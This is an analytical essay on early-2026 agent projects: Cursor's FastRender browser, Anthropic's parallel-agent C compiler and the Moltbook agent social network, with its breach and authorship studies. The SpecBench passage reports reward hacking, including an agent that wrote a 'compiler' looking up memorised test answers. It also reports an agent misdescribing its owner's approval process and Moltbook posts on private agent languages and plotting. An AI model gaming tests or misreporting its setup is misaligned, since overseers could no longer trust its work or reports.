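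The claim that FastRender merely wrapped someone else's engine went too far. Lin answered that the agents were writing the JavaScript virtual machine, the CSS cascade, several layout systems and the code that paints the page. Willison thought the obvious display errors showed that FastRender was not just a wrapper. But Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and he began removing those parts. He suggested that a browser could count as "from scratch" if it used only libraries that other major browsers also use, such as HarfBuzz for shaping text.

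The agents had chosen almost all the libraries. Lin had told them to build a browser from scratch but had not said which libraries that ruled out. One agent apparently added QuickJS to avoid waiting for the JavaScript engine that others were still writing. JavaScript did not work when Lin demonstrated the browser in his interview with Willison, because an agent had switched it off while the engine was unfinished. Truell's "custom JS VM" was therefore unfinished code that the browser could not use, and his claim about HTML parsing was at least partly wrong.

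Even the size of the project is uncertain. Lin reported over a million lines, Willison about 1.6 million lines of Rust, and Truell more than 3 million. They may have counted on different days or included different files. Line count is a poor measure of ability in any case, since agents can produce lines easily and a better programmer often needs fewer.

### One person, one agent, three days

The hype around FastRender annoyed embedding-shapes enough to try the same task with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tested the result on 27 January. It placed everything on his blog correctly except for one missing image. Many other sites came out badly, but the comparison with FastRender was still striking:

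| | FastRender | The one-agent browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 2,000 at peak | 1, with a programmer directing it |
| Time | about a week for the main run | 3 days |
| Lines of code | 1 million to over 3 million | about 20,000 |
| Outside Rust libraries | several, including parts of Servo | none |
| JavaScript | switched off | none |

The one-agent browser did rely on Windows, macOS and Linux to draw text and images, which Willison thought reasonable.

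The one-agent browser was the smaller achievement, but it is better evidence of what agents could do that month. FastRender may have succeeded because borrowed libraries did the difficult work, an engineer repaired the code, or an enormous budget paid for many failures. The one-agent browser used no outside libraries and was built in three days, which left much less time for failed attempts. Its 20,000 lines are also few enough for a person to review, and Willison found them fairly readable, whereas nobody could review FastRender's million lines in the week that the argument lasted.

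Even if agents had been unable to write a rendering engine, Cursor could have assembled one from existing parts and published much the same announcement. The announcement might then be only twice as probable if agents had the ability as if they did not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The replication, a small renderer with no borrowed engine, would be very hard to produce without the ability, so its ratio might be 50. Someone who began at even odds would become 67% confident that agents had the ability after the announcement alone, or 98% confident after the replication alone. These ratios are guesses, but the second should clearly be much larger.

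It also helps that Cursor sells coding agents, while embedding-shapes had just called Cursor's code "AI slop". Still, embedding-shapes wanted the second browser to succeed, because it was meant to show that a swarm was unnecessary. The published code and Willison's test matter more than the maker's motives.

However, the replication supports a different claim from Cursor's, because a talented engineer guided the agent for three days. It shows what an agent and an engineer can do together, but is little evidence of what agents can do alone. It also weakened the argument for swarms. Willison had been excited by FastRender because he saw it as the first real example of thousands of agents achieving something that nobody could achieve another way. After the replication, he wrote on Hacker News that he was still waiting for a compelling example.

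### Anthropic's C compiler

In February Anthropic published a similarly ambitious project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 agents write a compiler for C, the language of the Linux operating system. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used no libraries except Rust's standard library.

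The compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It also compiled the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC, the standard free compiler. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Opus 4.6, was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real-world project.

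Carlini used no planner. Each agent locked a task by creating a small file that named it, and if two agents tried to lock the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Similar locks had failed at Cursor, perhaps because all of its agents had to lock one shared file.

Carlini also reported what the compiler could not do:

- It could not produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC. Its attempt took over 60 kilobytes, the limit was 32, and it called on GCC for that stage.
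- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration video used GCC's.
- It failed to build some projects, so it could not simply replace an existing compiler.
- With every optimisation switched on, the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off.

He tried hard to fix several of these faults and largely failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

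### What a test suite does for an agent

Compilers and browsers have an advantage over most software because other people have already written detailed standards for them and thousands of tests based on those standards.

Suppose a half-finished compiler fails 300 of 10,000 tests. For each failure, an agent gets a short program and its expected result. The agent changes the compiler, reruns the tests and keeps the change only if no test that used to pass now fails. Sixteen agents can work on sixteen failures at once. A mistake usually means one more attempt and doesn't spoil later work, so errors compound much less than they did for AutoGPT.

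Carlini's 16 agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux. Because this was one huge test, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. His solution was to compile a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, which he knew to be correct. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one file in the selection. Repeatedly halving the selection would find a single faulty file among 1,024 in ten rounds. Each agent could then work on a different bug, though some files failed only in pairs, which took extra work to find. The method requires a finished compiler to compare with, so it would not help build the first program of its kind.

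*SWE-AGI* (2026), an independent benchmark, suggests how quickly agents improved at such tasks. Agents build software from written specifications in MoonBit, a little-used programming language, and hidden tests score the result. On the task based on the HTML standard, Opus 4.5 passed 56.5% of 8,221 tests, and Opus 4.6 passed all of them. Part of the difference was that Opus 4.6 worked for twelve and a half hours, while Opus 4.5 stopped after one. On the task based on the JavaScript standard, Opus 4.6 passed only 60.2% of the tests, which makes FastRender's missing JavaScript less surprising.

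Tests can also mislead. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, then scored their programs on hidden tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores were often much lower. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

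Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". The term fits the memorised answers, but an agent may also fail a combined test because of an ordinary mistake. Either way, a 99% pass rate on tests the agents could see probably overstates how well Carlini's compiler handles other programs.

### Reading the code, and reading the trend

Anthropic released the compiler's code with its full history, so Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, could examine it directly. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called it "real progress, a milestone for the industry". He found a competent textbook design, the sort a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project, and nothing new. Several flaws suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than find general solutions, and the list of reported bugs seemed to confirm that the compiler did poorly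 outside its test suite.

Lattner also reopened the question of what "from scratch" means. Carlini had called the work a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. But the model had been trained on the code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework beneath Clang, and Lattner thought it had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He did not object to this, since he had learned from GCC himself. Still, that training limits what the project shows, because an agent that can reproduce a well-documented kind of program may do much worse on an unfamiliar one.

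Because the code was open, people could make these judgements within days or weeks, whereas Devin's early critics had only a video and a benchmark score to examine. Some of the press reported success without waiting for the code to be examined. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* announced "a working browser" in its headline. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, was more careful, and told Fortune that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

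At the start of January, Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI, and that this would not even be surprising. He called existing test suites "the cheat code". On 19 January he wrote that he might have been "off by three years", because FastRender was roughly the quality he had imagined. This was generous, since few people would call a browser without JavaScript a full one. Eight days later, after trying the one-agent browser, he replaced his vague forecast with a more demanding one that would be easier to judge, predicting that a small team with AI assistance would build a production-grade browser by 2029.

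Cotra, the METR forecaster, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that agents already seemed to have a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified tasks like these two projects, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that agents completed work that would take people months or years when the results were easy to check. Some of those tasks had no published solution to copy.

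The compiler can also be seen as partly one long project and partly many short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, and a large test suite turns much of a compiler into something similar. Carlini's agents advanced steadily while the failures were separate, but stopped making progress when they reached Linux, which was one connected problem. On this reading, the compiler does not show that agents could manage any project of the same size. The result still matters in practice, because people can break up other projects and write tests for them.

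### What happened to the projects, and what people use

FastRender remained an experiment. Lin said in February that Cursor had never intended outsiders to use it, and that the first simple version's architecture could not have grown into a full browser. In a later run he listed the libraries that agents must not use, and within a few days the agents reorganised the badly broken code into a working state. Cursor offered some of its users part of the system that coordinates the agents.

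Carlini designed the compiler to test what models could barely do, and he planned to let Claude keep working on its faults in the days after he published it. The project also left him uneasy, because programmers might release software they had never checked themselves.

By November agents had helped produce a compiler with a much stronger guarantee of correctness. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week project in which parallel agents ported CompCert, an existing C compiler, to the proof-checking language Lean. CompCert comes with a mathematical proof that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the original. Because the proof covers every program that meets its conditions, and not just the programs tested, it largely addresses the concern that a compiler might work only on its tests. The agents were porting a design and a proof that people had already worked out, which is easier than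 inventing them.

Software companies also use agents to write large programs from scratch. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an internal project in which three engineers directed agents for five months, producing about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 accepted changes. That is close to the size of FastRender, but the project took months and engineers were in charge throughout.

The nearest equivalent browser in public use is Ladybird, a new browser with its own engine. People lead the project, and agents help write the code. Its first alpha came out on 23 November 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Ladybird's first alpha release* that in late October the developers asked agents to fill in what the browser was missing, using the shared test suite for web standards. In five days the number of tests Ladybird passed rose from about 2.12 million to 2.18 million, out of roughly 2.25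 million, and it overtook Apple's Safari. Most of the sites Willison tried worked, including some that run demanding programs inside the page.

Ladybird has not yet fulfilled his revised forecast but eventually could, though its developers began it well before agents could contribute much. Its founder, Andreas Kling, warns in *Ladybird is now in alpha* (2026) that it will sometimes crash and that he makes "no promises about security", and Willison will not use it to sign in to sensitive accounts. Kling had stopped accepting code from the public in June, because a large contribution no longer proved that somebody had worked hard on it. In the statement Willison (2026) quotes, Kling says it does not matter whether a person typed the code, as long as the people who add it to the browser will "answer for the consequences".

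## Moltbook, January 2026: who wrote the posts

Two weeks after Cursor announced its browser, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum intended only for AI agents. People could watch but officially could not post. Within days, screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness and founding a religion had spread well beyond the site. Programmers could check Cursor's browser by trying to compile its code, but readers had no similar way to check who wrote a Moltbook post. The same words could come from an agent acting alone, an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or a person posing as an agent.

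### OpenClaw, and how an agent came to post

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that Peter Steinberger created. It was once called Moltbot, which gave Moltbook its name. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can open and manage files, and it connects to messaging apps such as Signal and Discord (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

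AutoGPT started when a user typed in a goal, but OpenClaw runs all the time. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist, and its "skills", text files that explain how to do particular jobs. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners can also write a SOUL.md file that sets the agent's personality and beliefs, and a memory file carries information between sessions.

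Moltbook was one of these skills. An agent joined in four steps:

1. The owner told the agent to install the skill, and the agent registered an account with a single request to Moltbook's server.
2. The owner confirmed the account by email and with a public post on X.
3. The agent added Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist.
4. At each check, the agent downloaded Moltbook's latest instructions and followed them. It read the feed, perhaps commented or posted, and stopped until the next check.

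At first the agents checked in every four hours or more. On 5 February Moltbook changed its instructions to every 30 minutes.

Suppose an owner writes in SOUL.md that the agent is curious and likes philosophy. The agent wakes and reads a few posts about memory. Moltbook's skill file suggests topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life" (quoted in Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). The agent then posts a question about whether it is still the same agent after its memory is wiped. The owner chose the personality, Moltbook suggested the topic, and the model's training text supplied the ideas, though nobody told the agent to write that post.

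An agent that acts independently may be following an instruction to do so. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a configuration file with instructions that the agent has "FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook" and should not wait for human input.

### The posts that spread

Agents wrote about whether they were conscious, declared humans obsolete, and discussed private languages that people could not read. On 29 January one account announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." This began Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and shedding shells, which soon had five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt.

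These posts were not typical. Li reports that about 10% of posts made before the site's shutdown at the end of January contained words related to consciousness, but only about 0.5% mentioned Crustafarianism and 0.4% were hostile to humans. Much of the rest was spam. Of the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, 63% were in one general community, and almost two thirds of those, or about 40% of the total, were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

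Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, traced several of the most viral screenshots of supposed Moltbook posts. Li reports that they either led back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Even if no person had been involved, the posts about consciousness would have been poor evidence of feeling, because Moltbook's skill file encouraged them, much as Lemoine's questions had encouraged LaMDA's answers. Authorship matters more for the claim that agents left to themselves had begun to form a society.

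### What Wiz found in the database

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see what, but Moltbook's database had none. Schlicht had said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the coding to AI.

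With the key, anyone could read 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private conversations between agents, and the access tokens of every registered agent. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. Moltbook fixed the flaws within about three hours of Wiz's first report.

Repairing the database did not let Moltbook verify who wrote the posts. Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an account belonged to an AI or to "a human with a script". The claim that only agents could post was therefore false, but Wiz's findings do not show how many people posed as agents.

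The database also listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But Moltbook did not limit registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those million accounts, the other owners averaged about 29 agents each.

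Even 29 is misleading, because most registered accounts never posted. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, merged three collections of Moltbook data and found posts or comments from only 181,585 agents up to the middle of June. In the agent profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, all but eight of the 106,916 linked X accounts had just one agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms. That goes too far, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Still, the ratio of 88 to one comes from a registration counter that anyone could inflate, so it does not describe the accounts that wrote the posts.

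### Measuring human influence by timing

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to distinguish agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

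coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose one account posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.09. A second account also posts five times in 16 hours, but with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.4 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.6 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.6. Li would classify the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

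The study covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first two weeks. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts:

| Li's category | Coefficient | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
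| Too few posts to classify | – | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | human-seeded |
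| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | mixed | 7.2-fold | human-seeded |
| "My human" | unclassified | 3.9-fold | suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | unclassified | 1.6-fold | mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concluded that the posts behind the headlines were probably "human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

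The study also found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in roughly the first ten days. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps were posted on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributed all four accounts to one person running a script. Li admits that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator, but the accounts were very likely coordinated in some way.

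### Why irregular timing is weak evidence

An agent can post irregularly with no human prompting at all. Suppose it wakes on schedule but posts at only some of its wake-ups, each time with probability p. Over a long run, its coefficient of variation is then

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores about 0.71, which is "mixed". It scores below 0.5, and so counts as autonomous, only if it posts at more than three quarters of them. Agents that post selectively will therefore rarely qualify.

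OpenClaw also runs on people's own computers, which they turn off, and Moltbook changed the interval between checks during the study. The following examples are invented, but all of them describe fully automatic posting:

| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hourly posts each day, then nothing until the next morning because the computer is off | 1.8 | human-influenced |
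| Every four hours for five days, then every half-hour for five days | 1.2 | human-influenced |
| Every four hours, with 18 posts before a 44-hour shutdown and 18 after it | 1.3 | human-influenced |

The last example matters because Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown. The method can also mistake human-prompted posts for autonomous ones because, as Li acknowledges, a person can schedule prompts at regular times.

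Other researchers have interpreted timing very differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all actions, including comments, for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. Timing was irregular for 99 of them, although their median gaps were under four minutes and the busiest account had acted 58,995 times. They took these rapid bursts as a sign of automation. Lai and colleagues, like Li, treated regular timing as the sign of an automated agent, but they used a measure that a few long gaps barely affect. Of the 38,199 accounts that met their other conditions, 79% passed this timing test. The samples differ, so this does not show that 79% of agents were autonomous, but the share depends heavily on the measure.

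Li looked for support in other signals and found little. Neither signs of human direction in the text, such as advertising or reports of completed tasks, nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts had a significant association with timing. Li explains this by saying that each signal captures a different aspect of human influence, but it is equally possible that irregular timing does not measure human influence at all.

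The main support for the method was therefore the shutdown. Moltbook reset every agent's access, so accounts that people were actively operating should have returned sooner than neglected ones running on a timer. Li reports that they did, since 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, however, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, which would explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart. Both figures can be right because one covers six hours and the other four days, but the two explanations contradict each other.

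The dates are also doubtful. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Wiz first messaged Moltbook four hours after that supposed start, and Nagli could still edit posts after midnight. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study by different authors, counted 19,753 agents in Moltbook's comment network on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Its daily table has no entry for 1 February, so there may have been a shorter interruption then. Without reliable dates, the shutdown does little to validate the method.

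The result about viral themes is weaker than it sounds, even if the timing categories are right, because Li could classify the first account for only four themes. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and they were as likely as others to start a viral theme, the chance of finding no autonomous account among the four would still be 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

The falls after the shutdown do not settle the matter either. Li treats a fall of more than twofold as a sign of human seeding, and based the verdict on hostility to humans on this rule. But "my human" fell 3.9-fold, more than consciousness did, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of Moltbook's automated suggestions. Li also argues that the first consciousness post, which connected error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, was too sophisticated for "an untrained system". But the models behind these agents were highly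 trained, and they easily connect fields in this way.

Li disclosed in an author's note that the study took less than three weeks from data collection to manuscript, relied extensively on AI tools, and may contain errors. The four coordinated accounts are good evidence of manipulation, but the 54.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many agents people were prompting, and the study does not establish that people wrote the famous posts.

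### What owners said they did

Two other studies of the early network were more cautious. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone are not enough to determine the balance between human prompting and autonomy. In summer 2026, Lai and colleagues asked the agents' owners directly, interviewing 11 and surveying 53.

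Most of the owners interviewed said they set a direction and supplied material rather than writing individual posts. One had discussed books with his agent at length and said he "gave my agent a library card". An artist supplied material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs. In the survey, 53% of owners had supplied their own material to their agents and 45% had given them a persona. Nearly all had changed their agent's setup at some point.

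One agent posted philosophical questions about the gap between reasoning and physical action. Its owner had told it to make other agents want to hire a human, and to mention his product only when one of them asked how. The agent chose the wording of each post and said of the arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." A reader who saw only the posts could easily have mistaken a marketing campaign for an AI's spontaneous reflections. Sorting posts into "human" and "autonomous" would not describe them well either.

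The agents' descriptions of themselves were as unreliable as LaMDA's had been. One agent wrote that it could not post replies without its owner's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. Its owner said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

These owners are not a random sample. Lai and colleagues chose most of them because their agents were distinctive. All had kept an agent running for weeks, and all those interviewed were men. They also spoke months after January, and owners have a reason to play down any posts they wrote themselves. Nobody can check their accounts, because Moltbook keeps no record of whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

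Language models or simple scripts must have produced most of the text on Moltbook, since 17,000 people would not write millions of comments by hand, many of them within a minute of the post. But hardly anyone shared most of that text. A person could have written any of the few dozen famous posts in five minutes, so the volume and speed of the comments don't show who wrote those posts.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

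Even if agents had written every post on their own, Moltbook would be a society only if they responded to each other. Researchers can test this without knowing who wrote each post, and most who did found very little response.

One measure is reciprocity, the share of links in which the agent receiving a comment also comments on the other agent's posts. Ning Li found 1.1%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, and Zhang and colleagues (cited in *Autoreflection*, 2026) 4.1%. All three are far below the figures for human networks, which range from about 20 to 60%. Li's estimate is probably too low, because the study had the text of only 11.6% of comments, and a missing comment can make a two-way exchange look one-sided.

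Conversations were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of threads with comments, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. Using a language model trained to recognise arguments, the researchers found no argumentative connection between a comment and the post in 65% of cases.

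Li, Li and Zhou tested more directly whether agents influenced each other. They took up to 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post and up to 20 that it wrote afterwards. They then checked whether the later posts were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on, using numerical representations like those in BabyAGI's database. On average they were not, and the results looked much the same when the researchers replaced that post with a random one from the same day.

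They also checked whether agents learned from votes. For each run of ten posts, they tested whether the next ten became more like the most popular and less like the least popular. The results were almost identical when they shuffled the votes at random. They also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations. They called the pattern "interaction without influence".

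Their data end on 8 February, less than two weeks after the launch, and a subtler influence might take longer to appear. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 34 of 50 owners said that reactions from other agents had influenced their own agents quite a bit or a great deal. These owners had unusually distinctive and long-lived agents, and may have noticed a few memorable exchanges that an average over thousands of agents would hide. They may also have mistaken ordinary variation for influence.

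The studies differ on whether agents became more alike. Li, Li and Zhou found that Moltbook's content as a whole stayed diverse. Lai and colleagues analyzed nearly five months of data and found that the range of a typical agent's posts narrowed from week to week, while agents became only slightly more similar to one another. This pattern is more consistent with agents repeating themselves than with agents mainly copying each other, which one would expect to make them more alike than they became.

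A single instruction file on Moltbook's server seems to have affected the agents more than anything they wrote to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after each change. The files encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but their checklist did not include upvoting, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48%. Other things changed over the same weeks, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments.

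## How experts read Moltbook, and what agents did later in 2026

Experts began explaining Moltbook within days of its launch on 28 January, before most studies of its posts had appeared. Karpathy wrote on X that it was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". A takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer steer it. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quoted his remark and replied that "everything about Moltbook is hype". Most experts fell between these positions. Several thought the posts were largely theatre but expected agents to coordinate for real before long.

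### The post that Karpathy shared

Karpathy had also written that the agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately. He shared screenshots of a post that asked for spaces where people could not watch. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person posing as a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). But an account called Eudaemon_0 had told Karpathy that it was the agent behind a post on encrypted messages, apparently the same one, and that its owner could read everything it wrote. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, noticed in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that this owner had built the messaging app the account kept recommending. So either a person wrote the post or an agent wrote it while promoting its owner's product, and neither would show agents organising themselves.

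Karpathy soon conceded that he might be "overhyping" what people saw on the site, which he called a dumpster fire. But he was sure he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. More than 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, now shared one lasting store of text, and he thought nobody could predict what such networks would do as agents improved. He expected text that spread from agent to agent like a virus, and large groups acting in step. He thought his critics were judging the current state of the technology, while he was judging its rate of improvement. His claim about agent networks is much more careful than his claim about the site. It rests on the trend in capability, not on anything the agents had written, so the fake posts neither support it nor count against it.

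Will Douglas Heaven argued in *MIT Technology Review* on 6 February that Moltbook revealed at least as much about "our own current mania for AI" as about the future of agents. Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?* reposted part of his article, "Moltbook was peak AI theater". Dhruv Batra, once a leading AI researcher at Facebook, also thought the reaction revealed more about people than about machines. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared it to an earlier scare over two Facebook chatbots. The chatbots had drifted into garbled English while learning to bargain, and news stories claimed they had invented a secret language. The parallel is close, since agents' supposed secret languages were among Moltbook's most popular themes. But it explains only why people overreacted, and doesn't show whether they were overreacting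 to something real.

Heaven's article also quoted Cobus Greyling, of the agent software company Kore.ai, as saying that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *On Moltbook*). Greyling's claim goes too far, since most of the owners whom researchers later interviewed left individual posts to their agents. Harlan Stewart had traced several viral screenshots to people, but he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that autonomous agents were "not science fiction" and that companies were making fairly quick progress towards more powerful ones.

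### Real causes and real effects

Alexander proposed two checks for judging the posts without first deciding whether agents can mean what they write. The first is whether a post has a real cause, which means it corresponds to something true that led the agent to write it. An agent's complaint about its work on a cryptocurrency site would pass if the agent really works on one and complains more when the site has more bugs. The second is whether a post has a real effect, which means it changes what happens elsewhere. Posts about an agents' religion that forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath would pass if its members stopped using tools in their ordinary work that day.

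He compared this to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair. If the man plays the part so faithfully that he raises a horde and pillages the local bank, it no longer matters much that he is acting. Similarly, an agent that pretends to write a program has written one if the program runs.

In one post that failed the test, an agent thanked another for describing a better way to work and said it "used to spend weeks debating" the right architecture for its software. Alexander at first took this for a good example of agents learning from each other. Then he realised that no AI could spend weeks on such a question, and that the whole OpenClaw family of agents was only a few weeks old. The agent had never had the problem it described, so its thanks were not evidence that the advice had helped.

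In a more mundane post, an agent offered other agents $1 in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product, a system for paying AIs to advertise things, and then post about it. At least one agent seems to have done the job and collected the money, and Alexander was willing to believe that no person had helped. The sum was tiny, but the exchange was real by his criteria because text on Moltbook had led a second agent to do something it would not otherwise have done, and money had changed hands.

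Other cases are harder to classify. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander describes an agent called Emma that told a story from "last year", which other agents doubted because OpenClaw was so new. Emma pointed to a Reddit comment from eight months earlier in which a person told the same story and called the assistant Emma. The event was probably real, but the comment doesn't show that the agent remembered it, and Alexander could not work out how the agent knew of it. Its owner might have suggested the post, or somebody might have found the old comment and built an agent's memory around it.

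Alexander also sent his own agent to Moltbook, where it wrote much like the others. In one comment, it connected a discussion of memory to files it was in fact debugging for him at the time. This is modest evidence, but Alexander knew what he had told his agent to do, while readers of the famous posts didn't know what those agents had been told.

Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". Agents had founded religions, political movements and scams, but most attracted nobody except their founder, and after three days the site was "a graveyard of abandoned projects". He blamed the agents' time horizon, which he put at four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In four hours, a person could write a manifesto for a new religion but could not build a following. For the same reason, he doubted that a strike some agents had planned for 1 March would happen, but he said that even a small one would change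 his mind.

Another possible explanation is the scaffold. OpenClaw agents visited the site only in brief, scheduled sessions, and even a better model would have struggled to lead a movement that way. Which explanation is right affects how soon agents could improve, because a developer can change a scaffold in days, whereas a longer time horizon usually requires a new model.

Alexander expected the fakery to be temporary. Time horizons were doubling about every five months, so agents whose strikes failed in 2026 might really carry them out "in a few years". He also worried that role-play might weaken the training that normally keeps models from doing harm. Some agents were imitating evil plotting well, and he suspected that the plotting would become real as agents grew more capable.

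### A first look at populations of agents

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more enthusiastic and called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo" in *Import AI 443*. Earlier demonstrations had connected tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while this one connected tens of thousands on the real, disorderly internet. Clark asked about a future in which agents might pay one another or hire people, and developers might train new models on the site's most useful discussions. He also asked how agents might use such a shared "scratchpad" to influence newcomers and "unlock large-scale coordination".

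Clark's comparison with the Wright brothers is too generous. Their aeroplane flew, if only for seconds, but most studies found that agents on Moltbook barely affected one another. His question about the scratchpad was much better, and events soon made it concrete.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought that most of what happened on Moltbook was real, but that the more viral a post was, the more likely somebody had engineered it. Little of it surprised him. He thought it was a useful experiment because it let people see agents misbehave while the damage was small and fell mostly on reckless owners. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called Moltbook "mostly roleplaying by people & agents" (quoted in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*), but thought that independent agents coordinating in strange ways could quickly spiral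 out of control in future.

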